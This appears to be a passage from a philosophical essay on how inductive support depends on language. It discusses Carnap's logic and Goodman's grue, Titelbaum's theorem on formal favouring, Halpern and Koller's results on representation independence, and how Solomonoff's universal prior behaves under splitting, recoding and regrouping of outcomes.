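Two emeralds, a and b, are each either green or blue. Someone examines a before t and b only later. The table shows the probabilities that Carnap's rule gives in three vocabularies. In the third, the pair is the only object, and the basic predicates are "the first is green" and "the two match".

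| Possibility | "Green" basic | "Grue" basic | Pair as one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| a green, b green | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| a green, b blue | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| a blue, b green | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| a blue, b blue | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Probability that b is green, given that a is green | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If "grue" is basic, a green a and a blue b count as two grue emeralds, so this case gets the larger share of the probability. Seeing that a is green then makes it less likely that b is green. If the pair is treated as a single object, there is nothing to count, and the color of a doesn't affect the probability that b is green. The four atoms are the same in every column, so no vocabulary refines another. A logic that only counts atoms would give 1/2 in all three vocabularies, but in this example, observing a would never change the probability that b is green.

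Adding a predicate also changes the degree of support. Suppose we keep "green" and add "large", which has no logical connection with colour. An emerald can now be of four kinds, so there are ten possible totals for two emeralds, each with probability 1/10. Both emeralds are green in three of these totals, so the probability that both are green is 3/10. The probability that a is green is still 1/2. After we see that a is green, the probability that b is green is therefore 3/5 instead of 2/3, although we have learned nothing about the size of either emerald.

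More generally, with k logically independent predicates, the probability that the next emerald is green after n green ones is

$$\frac{n + 2^{k-1}}{n + 2^{k}}$$

After ten green emeralds, the probability that the next is green is 11/12 with one predicate, 6/7 with two, and about 0.505 with ten. A large enough vocabulary almost stops the reasoner from learning. Adding the predicate "large" is also a refinement, since it splits each of the four atoms into four. The refinement is uniform, so it would leave classical probability unchanged. It affects Carnap's logic because that logic assigns weights to totals, and the new predicate changes those totals.

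### Titelbaum's theorem

Titelbaum proves that the same kind of problem affects every formal account of evidential favouring for simple sentences. He considers a relation f(h₁, h₂, e), which holds when evidence e favours hypothesis h₁ over hypothesis h₂. The relation need not involve probabilities or other numbers, compare every pair of hypotheses, or be transitive. He assumes that e never favours both h₁ over h₂ and h₂ over h₁. He also assumes that the relation is substantive, meaning that it holds in at least one case where h₁, h₂ and e are logically independent, so that every combination of truth and falsity among them is possible.

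On a formal account, whether evidence favours one hypothesis over another depends only on how the symbols are arranged, not on which properties the predicates stand for. Suppose h₁ is "a is F or H", h₂ is "a is G or H", and e is "a is H or I". If we swap F and G throughout, each hypothesis turns into the other and e stays the same. So if e favours h₁ over h₂ on a formal account, it must also favour h₂ over h₁. This is impossible, so e favours neither. Titelbaum calls the requirement behind this argument the identical treatment of predicate permutations, and proves that no substantive relation can meet it. For any three logically independent propositions, he constructs a language in which swapping two predicates exchanges the hypotheses and leaves the evidence unchanged.

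For example, suppose every emerald is green, blue, red or yellow. The evidence is that the first emerald is green, and the hypotheses are that the second is green and that the second is blue. We again treat the pair as a single object. Let F mean "the second is green or red" and G mean "the second is blue or red". Then "the second is green" becomes "F and not G", and "the second is blue" becomes "G and not F". Swapping F and G exchanges the two hypotheses. The swap doesn't affect the evidence, because separate predicates of the pair describe the first emerald. So the evidence can't favour green over blue for the second emerald.

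In this example both hypotheses cover the same number of atoms. A change of vocabulary can exchange two hypotheses only if these numbers are equal, so Titelbaum's proof first makes them equal when they differ. For example, if h₂ covers two more atoms than h₁ in some region, he splits one of h₁'s atoms into three and leaves h₂'s atoms whole. This uneven refinement resembles those Norton calls malicious, and it relies on the assumption that there is always another property logically independent of those already named.

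For Titelbaum, a formal account needs to work only in languages that are faithful and adequate. A language is faithful if every combination of its atomic sentences describes a real possibility, and adequate if it can express whatever bears on the case. He assumes that a language is adequate if it can express everything that some other adequate language can.

A defender of Carnap could resist this assumption. The language of pairs can express every proposition about the two emeralds, but its sentences no longer show that "the first is green" and "the second is green" attribute the same property to two things. Learning from experience in Carnap's logic depends on this information. But speakers of the grue language can make the same argument for grue. For them, a green emerald examined before t and a blue one examined later share a property that sentences using "green" and "blue" don't show,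 so the defender still needs a reason to prefer one kind of sameness to the other.

The theorem is also limited to languages without quantifiers, which can express that each of a finite list of emeralds is green, but not that all emeralds are. Titelbaum thinks the best objection to his result starts from this limit, since favouring might appear only when the evidence has a richer logical form. But it would be strange if simple observations never favoured one simple prediction over another. The proof also doesn't apply to a hypothesis and its negation. No permutation of predicates can exchange the two, because every permutation maps the atom in which all predicates hold to itself. To cover this case, the theorem would need a stronger condition that also lets a predicate swap places with its negation.

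### Objective support after the theorem

If evidence favours "green" over "grue", something besides the evidence has to make the difference. An obvious candidate is a list of the special properties that the philosopher David Lewis called natural. Titelbaum imagines an investigator called Pedro who tries to infer this list from his evidence. No observation entails that green is natural and grue isn't, so Pedro has to ask which list the evidence favours, and he can't answer this without a list. Working out the list and what the evidence favours together doesn't help, because any method he uses still takes two hypotheses and some evidence and returns a verdict, so the theorem applies to it. If the method's verdicts are substantive, it must give some properties preference before Pedro consults any evidence.

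A believer in objective support could reply that people know a priori which properties are special. Titelbaum doubts this, partly because such judgements have often been wrong. For example, "odourless" may have seemed a natural way to group substances, but the chemicals people can smell turn out to have almost nothing else in common.

Another possible view is that evidence does favour some hypotheses, but people can't determine which. Titelbaum finds this hard to accept. His example is a chemist in Antoine Lavoisier's time whose evidence is neutral between oxygen and phlogiston, the substance that an older theory used to explain burning. Since oxygen is a natural kind, the chemist would be justified in predicting that an imagined experiment will turn out as the oxygen theory implies. After imagining enough experiments, the chemist could count these predictions as support for the oxygen theory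 without performing any of the experiments.

Titelbaum suggests giving up the idea that the evidence and the hypotheses alone determine which hypothesis the evidence favours. On this view, support also depends on something else, such as a person's prior or native vocabulary, so two people with the same evidence can rationally reach different conclusions. Subjective Bayesians already hold this view.

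In *An Empirical Approach to Symmetry and Probability*, North (2010) argues that a priori symmetries need never constrain probabilities, even at the start of inquiry. On her account, predictions based on symmetry, such as equal chances for the two sides of a fair coin, succeed for empirical reasons. If she is right, we need not treat F and G alike before the evidence comes in. Titelbaum can agree, since his theorem shows that a substantive relation must treat some predicates differently, but neither argument establishes which predicates to prefer.

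### Representation dependence in artificial intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence have faced a similar problem in systems that reason from incomplete statistical information. A well-known method, maximum entropy, selects the probability distribution μ with the greatest entropy, −Σ μ(x) log μ(x), from those that satisfy the known constraints. This is roughly the most even of them. With no constraints, the method makes every state equally probable.

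Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, give an example of how this method depends on language. We know nothing about whether an object is colorful. If "colorful" is the only proposition in the language, there are two states, and the probability that the object is colorful is 1/2. If the language instead has "red", "blue" and "green", and "colorful" means that at least one of them is true, there are eight states. The object is colorful in seven of them, so the probability is 7/8.

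In the other example, we know that half of all birds fly. With "bird" and "fly" as the basic predicates, there are four states, and giving each a probability of 1/4 satisfies this constraint. The probability that something is a bird is then 1/2. We could instead use "bird" and "flying-bird" as the basic predicates. Every flying bird is a bird, so there are only three states: flying bird, flightless bird and non-bird. Giving each a probability of 1/3 also satisfies the constraint, but it raises the probability that something is a bird to 2/3.

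Both changes of language also affect how finely we divide the possibilities. The three colour words split "colorful" into seven states but leave "not colorful" as one, while "flying-bird" puts non-birds that fly in the same state as non-birds that don't.

To find out whether any method avoids such dependence, Halpern and Koller define an inference procedure broadly. It takes a knowledge base, which is a set of constraints on probabilities, selects some of the distributions that satisfy it, and infers whatever is true of all the selected distributions. A change of representation is a map f that translates each event described in one language into an event described in another, and preserves "or" and "not". The map is faithful if S entails T exactly when f(S) entails f(T). A procedure is representation independent if, for every faithful map, it infers the conclusion θ from a knowledge base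 exactly when it infers the translation of θ from the translation of the knowledge base.

An objective knowledge base contains only the statement that some event T is certain. Halpern and Koller prove that a representation-independent procedure is essentially entailment on every such knowledge base. If T entails S, the procedure can give S probability 1, and if T rules S out, it can give S probability 0. Otherwise, it can only place the probability of S somewhere between 0 and 1.

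Suppose that a procedure's probabilities don't depend on the choice of language, and that with no information it gives "colorful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. One faithful map translates "colorful" as "red", another as "blue" and a third as "green", so each of these must also have probability α. A fourth translates it as "red, blue or green", so this must have probability α too. But if an object can have only one colour, the probability of "red, blue or green" is 3α, which can't equal α because α is greater than 0.

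When a knowledge base contains probabilities other than 0 and 1, a representation-independent procedure can infer more than the knowledge base entails. For example, suppose a procedure infers that an event has a probability of at least 1/3 when given only that the probability is at least 1/4, and otherwise sticks to entailment. This procedure is representation independent on finite sets of states, although it is not a reasonable way to draw inferences. Halpern and Koller had claimed a stronger theorem in a 1995 version of their paper, and Jaeger (1996) used a similar procedure to show that the claim was wrong. To reduce a procedure to essential entailment on every knowledge base, Halpern and Koller need a stronger condition called robustness. A robust procedure never changes its conclusions when we add information that links the old vocabulary to a new one but has no consequences in the old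 vocabulary.

### The conflict with default independence

Halpern and Koller also prove that no representation-independent procedure can assume independence by default. A procedure does this if it treats two propositions as probabilistically independent when they come from separate vocabularies and nothing we know connects them. This default is useful because it lets a reasoner ignore irrelevant information. For example, if we know only that at least 90% of birds fly, entailment alone doesn't let us conclude anything about red birds, since they may be the exception.

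The "grue" example shows the conflict, with "blue" here standing for every colour except green. Suppose we know only that the probability of someone examining a certain emerald before t is neither 0 nor 1. By default, whether the emerald is green is independent of whether someone examines it before t. Replacing "green" with "grue" is a faithful change of language, so whether the emerald is grue must also be independent of this. Let g be the probability that it is green. Then the probability that it is grue is g if someone examines it before t, when "grue" means "green", and 1 − g otherwise, when "grue" means "not green". Independence requires these to be equal, so g is 1/2. Further faithful changes of language give probability 1/2 to each of three mutually exclusive colours, for an impossible total of 3/2.

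A procedure that ignores irrelevant information therefore has to treat "green" differently from "grue". Otherwise its conclusions will contradict one another.

### Invariance under some changes of language

Halpern and Koller propose requiring invariance only under changes of language that seem reasonable. For instance, we might be willing to replace "colorful" with "red, blue or green", but not "red" with "sparrow".

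Halpern and Koller's construction starts by choosing a set of prior distributions for each language. When information arrives, the procedure replaces each prior with the closest distribution, measured by relative entropy, that satisfies the new constraints. If the information is only that some event occurred, this is ordinary conditioning. Halpern and Koller prove that the procedure is invariant under a faithful map f exactly when the priors for the two languages correspond, meaning that every prior in one set has a partner in the other that gives translated events the same probabilities. If the priors correspond at the start, all later conclusions will too.

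Maximum entropy is the special case in which each language has a single, uniform prior. It is invariant under any map that sends each state to the same number of new states. These maps are the uniform refinements, and classical probability is stable under them. The probability of "colorful" rose from 1/2 to 7/8 because the three colour words divided the states unevenly. At the opposite extreme, invariance under every faithful map requires us to include all priors that give no possible event a probability of 0 or 1, which leads back to essential entailment.

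Halpern and Koller also describe an intermediate procedure that keeps default independence. They divide the vocabulary into groups, such as words for colours and words for birds, and take all the priors that make the groups independent. The procedure is invariant under any faithful change within a group and under reordering the groups. It is not invariant under changes that mix groups, so it does not have to treat "grue", which mixes colour with time of examination, in the same way as "green".

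This procedure gives up much less than entailment does, but it still doesn't provide a theory of induction. With no information, it gives no definite probability to "colorful", because its priors include every possible value. And if the colour of each emerald is a separate group, all of its priors make the emeralds independent, so seeing ten green ones doesn't change the probability that the next is green. To learn from the first ten, we need priors that connect the emeralds, and we then have to decide whether to connect them by greenness or by grueness.

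### How the premises compare

The theorems of Norton, Titelbaum, and Halpern and Koller reach similar conclusions from different premises.

| | Norton | Titelbaum | Halpern and Koller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Strength of support | Evidence favouring one hypothesis over another | Probabilities inferred from a knowledge base |
| What must make no difference | Names of atoms and, in the limit, further refinement | Names of predicates in any faithful and adequate language | Any faithful change of representation |
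| Other main premise | Continuity | An endless supply of independent properties | Acceptance of translated knowledge bases |
| What remains | A single strength for every case | No favouring among logically independent propositions | Essentially entailment, if the knowledge base is objective |

Unlike Norton, Halpern and Koller don't require deductive definability and allow hand-picked priors for each language, so their result depends entirely on invariance. They require exact agreement between languages, while Norton requires agreement only in the limit. Even so, their theorem rules out less than his, since a procedure can still sort hypotheses into certain, impossible and in between. Norton's theorem allows something close to this if the continuity condition is dropped.

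Titelbaum's argument doesn't use limits, so denying that strengths of support must settle as refinement continues doesn't answer it. But he assumes that favouring holds between propositions, whatever language expresses them. Halpern and Koller require conclusions to still hold after translation, and Norton requires a single value however we divide the possibilities. Someone who thinks support is always relative to a language can therefore reject a premise of each theorem.

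### Is a language a kind of evidence?

The philosopher Jon Williamson defends a version of objective Bayesianism that uses maximum entropy. He accepts that rational degrees of belief depend on language, but argues that a language carries information about the world. People tend to keep the words that help them describe and predict things. English may therefore have an everyday word for green and none for grue because of long experience of how coloured things behave. If so, the dependence of support on language is no more worrying than its dependence on evidence.

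Halpern and Koller think their results lend some support to the view that the choice of language counts as evidence. They point out that machine learning researchers have long accepted that learning from evidence requires a bias, and a choice of representation is one way to provide it. But they also describe a case against the view. Two agents have different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, although both can talk about the distance to a certain tree. On this view, the agents may hold different beliefs about the distance, and each should adopt the other's beliefs if they swap sensors. Halpern and Koller find this unreasonable, since neither agent has observed anything.

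Williamson's reply works better for a language that has developed through long use than for a newly installed sensor. But even a long-used vocabulary can be part of what is in dispute. Titelbaum considers the advice that scientists should apply maximum entropy in whatever language they already use. In Lavoisier's time, chemists were trying to find out whether the established term "phlogiston" or the new term "oxygen" referred to something real, and relying on the older term would have given them the wrong answer.

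Past success can't explain a preference for "green" over "grue" either. Before t, whenever the prediction that an emerald would be green was correct, the prediction that it would be grue was correct too. Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" predicates, meaning those that people have actually used in many past predictions. This favors "green", but only because of how people have spoken. A community that had always used "grue" in its predictions would have the same reason to expect blue emeralds after t as we have to expect green ones.

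Williamson's view also has an awkward consequence for Carnap's logic. In the earlier calculation, adding nine predicates unrelated to colour reduced the probability of another green emerald from 11/12 to about 0.505. If vocabulary is evidence, coining nine words would have to be strong evidence that past colours are a poor guide to future ones, which is hard to believe. A defender could count only words with a record of usefulness, and add that record to the data as ordinary evidence. But we would have to describe the record in some language, and how strongly it supports "the next emerald is green" would depend on the predicates we chose.

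## What happens when outcomes are split or recoded under a universal prior

Norton's theorem applies only to deductively definable logics, in which entailments determine every strength of support. A universal prior M doesn't give such a logic. If the atoms are the strings of n binary digits, entailment doesn't distinguish one from another, so a deductively definable logic would have to give them all the same support. But if the reference machine has a 20-bit program that prints 0s forever, M gives the string of thirty 0s at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million. There are 2^30 strings of that length and their values add up to at most 1, so the average is at most one in a billion. The string of 0s therefore gets at least a thousand times the average, and this minimum ratio doubles with every further digit.

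The choice of code for the observations and the choice of reference machine break the symmetry. The code determines which course of events is recorded as thirty 0s, and the machine determines which strings have short programs.

A universal prior still weights the machine's inputs equally, as a construction in Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) shows. The construction pads every program with arbitrary bits to a common length l and counts the inputs of that length that print something beginning with x. As l grows, their share of all 2^l inputs never falls, and it approaches M(x). On toy machine A, the eight three-bit inputs are enough to calculate M for ten 0s. Four start with 0 and print 0s forever, two start with 10 and print 1s, and 110 and 111 each print ten 0s and then do something else. Six of the eight print ten 0s, which gives the value of 3/4 found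 earlier.

M is therefore classical probability with the machine's inputs as atoms. Norton's examples of external inductive content include Solomonoff's prior and the decision to treat a particular set of atoms as equally supported. On Hutter's construction, adopting Solomonoff's prior is one way of making that decision.

### Is the preference for short programs an assumption about the world?

Norton holds that a universal prior avoids the theorem only by giving up completeness. The extra probability it gives to algorithmically simple hypotheses is stipulated on the assumption that nature favours them. *No Place to Stand* treats that assumption as contingent.

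Hutter argues for the preference a priori. He calls a prior objective if it follows from rational principles that everyone without relevant extra knowledge should ideally adopt. One such principle, which he takes from Epicurus, is to keep every explanation consistent with the data. Before any data arrive, this means giving every hypothesis a positive weight. By Occam's razor, simpler hypotheses should get more weight. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) satisfy both principles, but so do many others, such as 2^(−2K(ν)). Hutter therefore also appeals to the consequences of his choice. If a computable distribution μ generates the data, the expected error of the predictions, summed over all time, is at most K(μ) ln 2. No other prior that a short program can compute improves on this by more than a constant.

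This guarantee assumes that the data come from a computable source, not that nature favours simple hypotheses. That is also a claim about the world, but a much weaker one than the claim Norton attributes to Solomonoff. If the source is complicated, K(μ) is large and the bound is weaker, but it still holds. The guarantee holds for every reference machine, with K measured on that machine, so it covers both reasoners who expect another 0 after ten 0s and reasoners who expect a 1. It is a good reason to use some universal prior for prediction, but it doesn't determine how strongly ten 0s support "always zero".

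Part of the preference for simplicity follows from the axioms of probability alone. If the weights of infinitely many hypotheses add up to at most 1, only finitely many of them can exceed one in a million, or any other positive amount. So under every prior, the weights must shrink towards zero as the hypotheses' shortest descriptions get longer. Norton could accept this without changing his position, because it is just as true in a language where "grue" has a short description, and it allows any finite number of complicated hypotheses to have large weights.

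### Splitting a string into its continuations

Norton's theorem also relies on refinement. Here, we can split "the output begins with x" into "the output begins with x0" and "the output begins with x1", then split each of these in the same way, and so on. If the output never ends, the two parts together are equivalent to the original statement, so this is a disjunctive refinement.

M can nevertheless give the parts less total weight than the whole. Suppose M(x) is 0.50, M(x0) is 0.25 and M(x1) is 0.15. The missing 0.10 belongs to programs that print x and nothing more. Hutter (2003) explains in *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* that some of these programs stop after printing x, while others run forever without printing another digit.

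Wood and colleagues prove that for every string x of n digits, the missing share of M(x) is at least c·2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program for the number n, and c is a positive constant that depends on the machine. The proof uses programs that contain a description of n and halt after n digits. Simple numbers have short descriptions, so this lower limit is higher at a length such as 2^20 than at most lengths near it.

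If we split x into all its continuations by k further digits, the total is

$$S_k(x) = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}^k} M(xy)$$

No split can increase this total, and it can't go below zero, so it converges as k grows. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* identifies the limit as the chance that the machine, given random bits, prints an infinite sequence beginning with x. Programs that print only finitely many digits drop out of the sum once the continuations are longer than their output. The limit is the value that the measure mixture assigns to x.

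The total therefore has a limit that doesn't depend on which branches we split first. Once the total is within 0.001 of the limit, further splits can't raise it or push it below the limit, so it stays within 0.001 even if we split one branch a thousand times and leave the rest alone. Norton's malicious refinements have no effect within this family. The support that x gives to "the next digit is 0" also converges, because it is the ratio of two totals that both converge, and the limit of the denominator is above zero.

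But it may settle at a value far from its initial one. The table continues the toy example with made-up values. In this example, many of the programs that print x0 stop soon afterwards.

| Digits added to x | Total through x0 | Total through x1 | Total for x | Chance that 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.517 |
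| 3 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.435 |
| Limit | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.333 |

After one split, 0 appears more likely than 1, but in the limit 1 is twice as likely as 0. There is also no general way to tell how close the limit is. On toy machine A, the total for outputs that begin with 0 stays at 3/4 until the continuations reach eleven digits, then drops to 5/8. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* proves that on some universal machines, no algorithm can take an arbitrary x and produce a series of estimates that converges to the limit for x, even with unlimited time.

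Norton's stability condition covers every refinement, but the tree contains only some of them. It can't represent a split based on something the digits don't record, such as the size of an emerald when they record only its colour.

### Normalisation

Before any splitting, the chances of a 0 and a 1 in the toy example are 0.50 and 0.30, which add up to only 0.80. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls this the semi-measure problem. It is a problem because there are well-known arguments that rational beliefs must obey the axioms of probability. One of these uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Someone with these beliefs should be willing to sell a ticket for 0.50 that pays 1 if the next digit is 0, and another for 0.30 that pays 1 if it is 1. As long as there is a next digit, the seller collects 0.80 and pays out 1, losing 0.20.

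Solomonoff's normalisation removes the gap. It gives the empty string a value of 1 and then defines, for each digit a,

$$M_{norm}(xa) = M_{norm}(x)\,\frac{M(xa)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

In the toy example, the chance of a 0 rises from 0.50 to 0.25/0.40, or 0.625, and the chance of a 1 rises from 0.30 to 0.375. Their ratio remains 5 to 3.

The new chance of a 0 is the table's value for a single added digit. Normalising means assuming at each step that there will be one more digit and ignoring whatever might happen after it. Using the rescaled measure mixture means assuming from the start that the digits will never stop, which gives 0.333. Someone who is sure the sequence is infinite seems to have more reason to use the measure mixture, but on some machines no algorithm can approach its values. Normalised values are easier to work with. They are never lower than those of M, so they keep its dominance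 and prediction guarantees. An algorithm can no longer approximate them from below, but it can still produce estimates that converge to them.

Neth also mentions a way to leave M as it is, which is to treat it as an ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite strings. The missing 0.10 is then the probability that the sequence ends after x. On this reading x splits into three parts, worth 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and nothing is missing. The ticket seller no longer faces a certain loss either, since neither ticket pays if the sequence ends. (For an agent, the possibility of an ending also affects how much future reward to expect.)

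With the same data and reference machine, the chance of a 0 is therefore 0.50 if "the sequence ends here" counts as a possible outcome, and 0.625 or 0.333 if it doesn't, depending on when we rule it out.

### Recoding the observations

Recoding, unlike splitting, changes the recorded digits. Let f be a reversible, computable rule that maps each string to one of the same length, where adding digits to a string never changes how f recodes the earlier ones. For example, f could flip every digit after the tenth, which is a binary version of "grue".

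Let U be the reference machine. Let U′ be the machine that runs U and applies f in reverse to the output before printing it. U′ can do this digit by digit, because the first n digits of U's output determine the first n digits of the result, so it never has to erase anything. A program makes U′ print something beginning with x exactly when the same program makes U print something beginning with f(x). The sums that define M then contain the same programs with the same lengths, and

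$$M_{U'}(x) = M_U(f(x))$$

U′ is also universal, because it can imitate any monotone machine T. The machine that runs T and then applies f to its output is on U's list of all monotone machines, so it has a code word. On U′, the same code word produces T's own output, since the reversal cancels f.

For recodings of this kind, an observer who recodes the data and then uses machine U therefore gets the same probabilities as one who leaves the data alone and uses machine U′.

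If we flip every output digit of machine A after the tenth, the one-bit program prints ten 0s and then 1s, and program 110 prints 0s forever. The result is machine B, except that program 10 now prints ten 1s and then 0s, which makes no difference once the first digit is 0. Suppose two observers use machine A and have each recorded ten 0s, but the second plans to swap 0 and 1 in the record from the eleventh digit on. The hypothesis that the device always prints 0 has a posterior of 2/3 for the first observer. For the second, the same hypothesis predicts a record of ten 0s followed by 1s, so its posterior is 1/6.

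Neth argues that which of two programs is shorter depends on which operations are basic on the machine. On a natural machine, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s, by a few lines in Python. On what he calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter. A universal prior therefore can't explain by itself why we should expect green emeralds instead of grue ones.

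Recoding the outcomes is equivalent to changing the machine, but some changes of machine can't be reproduced by recoding. Recoding only moves the values of M from one string to another of the same length, so it can't turn a machine on which the most likely ten-digit string has a value of 0.3 into one on which it has a value of 0.9. Agreeing on a code for the observations therefore leaves the choice of machine completely open. Agreeing on a machine without a code doesn't determine the value of M for our observations either, since we still don't know which string represents them.

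Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing which code word stands for which machine, because two universal machines that use the same code words for the same simulated machines always print the same output. They think it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. But U and U′ attach the same set of code words to different machines, and they do so only because somebody wrote down the observations differently. So an argument that an encoding of programs is natural would also need an argument that an encoding of the data is natural.

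One could look instead for a machine on which recoding makes no difference. This is possible for a single recoding. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* describes a machine that runs U on inputs beginning with 00, and runs U with every output digit flipped on inputs beginning with 01. These inputs contribute equally to the value of a string and to the value of its opposite. (The machine also has some extra programs, added for the purposes of a proof, that upset the balance.)

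No universal prior M is unchanged by every recoding of the observations. Given any two strings of n binary digits, the rule that flips the positions where they differ turns one into the other. If M were unchanged by all such rules, it would give every string of n digits the same value, at most 2^(−n). This would be indifference over sequences, which rules out learning from the observations. But M's value for a string of 0s never falls below the fixed weight of a program that prints 0s forever, however long the string is. Every universal prior therefore depends on how the observations are coded.

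### Reparametrisation and regrouping

Hutter claims that simple changes of description alter universal weights by at most a constant factor. His examples concern hypotheses about chances, where older methods for choosing priors have difficulties.

Let θ be a coin's chance of landing heads. If we spread belief evenly over θ, the probability that θ is below 1/4 is 1/4. If we instead spread belief evenly over θ′ = √θ, that probability is 1/2, since θ is below 1/4 exactly when θ′ is below 1/2. A method for choosing priors is reparametrisation invariant if applying it to θ′ gives the same result as applying it to θ and then converting the result to θ′. Spreading belief evenly is not invariant, but the statistician Harold Jeffreys's method, which gives a prior proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)) for a coin, is.

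Jeffreys's prior fails a stricter requirement, regrouping invariance, which allows several hypotheses in one description to correspond to a single hypothesis in the other. In the raven example, the observer split "not black" into "white" and "coloured". Suppose there are d categories and each counts as though we had already seen it α times. After n ravens, all of them black, the probability that the next one is black is (n + α)/(n + dα). The even spread has α = 1, which gives the figures in the earlier example. For two categories, Jeffreys's prior has α = 1/2. Using the same α for three categories lowers the probability after ten black ravens from 0.955 to 0.913. Hutter points out that we can treat categories alike under every grouping only by setting α to 0, but then a single black raven makes us certain that the next will be black.

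A universal prior gives each computable value of θ the weight 2^(−K(θ)) and all other values zero, rather than spreading weight over a continuum. Suppose θ′ = f(θ), where f is a computable, reversible change of parameter. Adding a program for f to a program for θ′ gives a program for θ, so K(θ) can't exceed K(θ′) by much more than K(f). The same holds in the other direction, so the two sets of weights agree to within a factor of about 2^(K(f)).

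For regrouping, let f assign each fine-grained hypothesis θ′ to the coarser hypothesis θ that contains it. Hutter proves that

$$\sum_{\theta'\,:\,f(\theta')=\theta} 2^{-K(\theta')} \approx 2^{-K(\theta)}$$

where ≈ means equality up to a constant factor that depends on f. The sum can't be much larger than the right-hand side, because these sums are themselves a lower semicomputable assignment that totals at most 1, and the weights 2^(−K) dominate every assignment of this kind. It can't be much smaller either. One member of each group, the first in a fixed ordering, is easy to compute from θ, and its weight alone is enough.

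This gives some protection against the accomplice in Norton's example of the art thief. Suppose each hiding place has a name such as "Boston, number 57" and gets a universal weight. However many places the accomplice lists in Boston, their total weight stays within a fixed factor of the weight of "Boston" itself, because higher numbers mostly need longer programs. The accomplice now has to manipulate the names of the hiding places instead of how many there are. If all hiding places go by code numbers, for instance, the accomplice can assign the simplest ones to New York. The rule that matches code numbers to cities is part of f, and Hutter's result permits a larger shift when that rule is more complicated.

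A similar argument covers irrelevant observations. Suppose we record an unrelated digit after each original one and add up M over all values of the extra digits. The sum is a lower semicomputable semimeasure on the original digits, so M dominates it. The sum also dominates M, because M includes the hypothesis that the original digits follow M and the extra ones are coin tosses. Recording the extra digits therefore changes the probability of any string of original digits by at most a fixed factor, however long the string is.

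Carnap's logic has no such bound. With "green" as the only predicate, the probability that 1,000 emeralds are all green is 1/1001. Adding the predicate "large" lowers it by a factor of about 167, to about 6 in a million, and this factor keeps growing with the number of emeralds.

### What the constant factor leaves open

The protection this provides depends on the size of the factor. The thief example has only four cities, so even a factor of ten could change the main suspect. Hutter considers a constant of 100 reasonable, and perhaps even one of 2^30. The constant is an exponent in these results, so a value of 100 allows the weight of a hypothesis to change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. He sets the constants aside for most of the paper, but at the end he lists them, along with dependence on the machine, among the problems of the approach. He also says that predictions for strings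 shorter than a typical compiler, a program that translates one machine's programs for another, "can be arbitrary".

Flipping every digit after the tenth is a simple rule, so "always zero" and "ten 0s, then 1s" each keep roughly their old weight under it (in Hutter's sense, up to a constant). The rule exchanges the two hypotheses, but invariance up to a constant doesn't determine which has the greater weight, and we need to know that to say which one ten 0s support more.

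Norton asks for strengths that approach a limit as refinement continues. Hutter's result only keeps a weight within a range for each redescription f of the hypotheses, and the weight can still vary within that range. The range is wider for a more complicated f, which has a larger K(f), so no single range covers every redescription.

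## What counts as a hypothesis under a universal prior

Hutter's results on redescription are about the weights of hypotheses, but M assigns probabilities to strings of data. Different weights can produce the same M, so choosing an M doesn't determine how strongly ten 0s support "always zero". We also have to decide what kind of thing this hypothesis is.

A hypothesis could be a set of data sequences, such as the set whose only member is the endless string of 0s. Its probability is then the probability that the data belong to the set. It could also be a component of a universal mixture, one of the semimeasures on Levin's list, with its weight in the sum as its prior. Or it could be a program p for the reference machine, with a prior of 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Sterkenburg (2018) points out in *Universal Prediction* that Solomonoff sometimes thought of programs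 in this way, describing the machine's input as the "cause" of the observed output.

### One prior, several degrees of support

Suppose a toy machine prints 0s forever if its input begins with 00 or 01. If the input begins with 1, the machine copies whatever follows. On random input, it therefore prints 0s forever with probability 1/2 and otherwise behaves like a fair coin. Let Z be the distribution that is certain of 0s and F the fair coin. The machine's prior is

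$$\xi(x) = 0.5\,Z(x) + 0.5\,F(x)$$

Now let B be a blend of the two, with 4/9 of Z and 5/9 of F. The same prior is also

$$\xi(x) = 0.1\,Z(x) + 0.9\,B(x)$$

The two lines agree on the probability of every string, and therefore on every prediction. The weight of Z drops from 0.5 to 0.1 only because the other 0.4 is now inside the blend.

Bayes' rule updates the components' weights as it would any other priors. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states that the mixture's prediction is then the average of its components' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. The table shows the results for a run of 0s.

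| 0s observed | Z in the even mixture | Z in the rewritten mixture | Program 00 | Set containing only the endless 0s | Chance of another 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.194 | 0.485 | 0.970 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the rewritten mixture, B gets the remaining weight of 0.8. After many 0s, B gives another 0 almost as high a probability as Z does. More 0s can't distinguish between them, because B gives every run of 0s a probability of at least 4/9. The probability of program 00 can't exceed 1/2, because program 01 always prints the same output as 00.

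The set gets the same support however we write the mixture. A fair coin gives any single infinite sequence a probability of zero, so all of the set's probability comes from Z, wherever Z appears in the sum. In *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, Hutter (2006) says that one advantage of Solomonoff's prior is that it can confirm universal hypotheses, which Laplace's rule can't do for "always zero". This is true of hypotheses as sets, but for components it depends on how we write the mixture.

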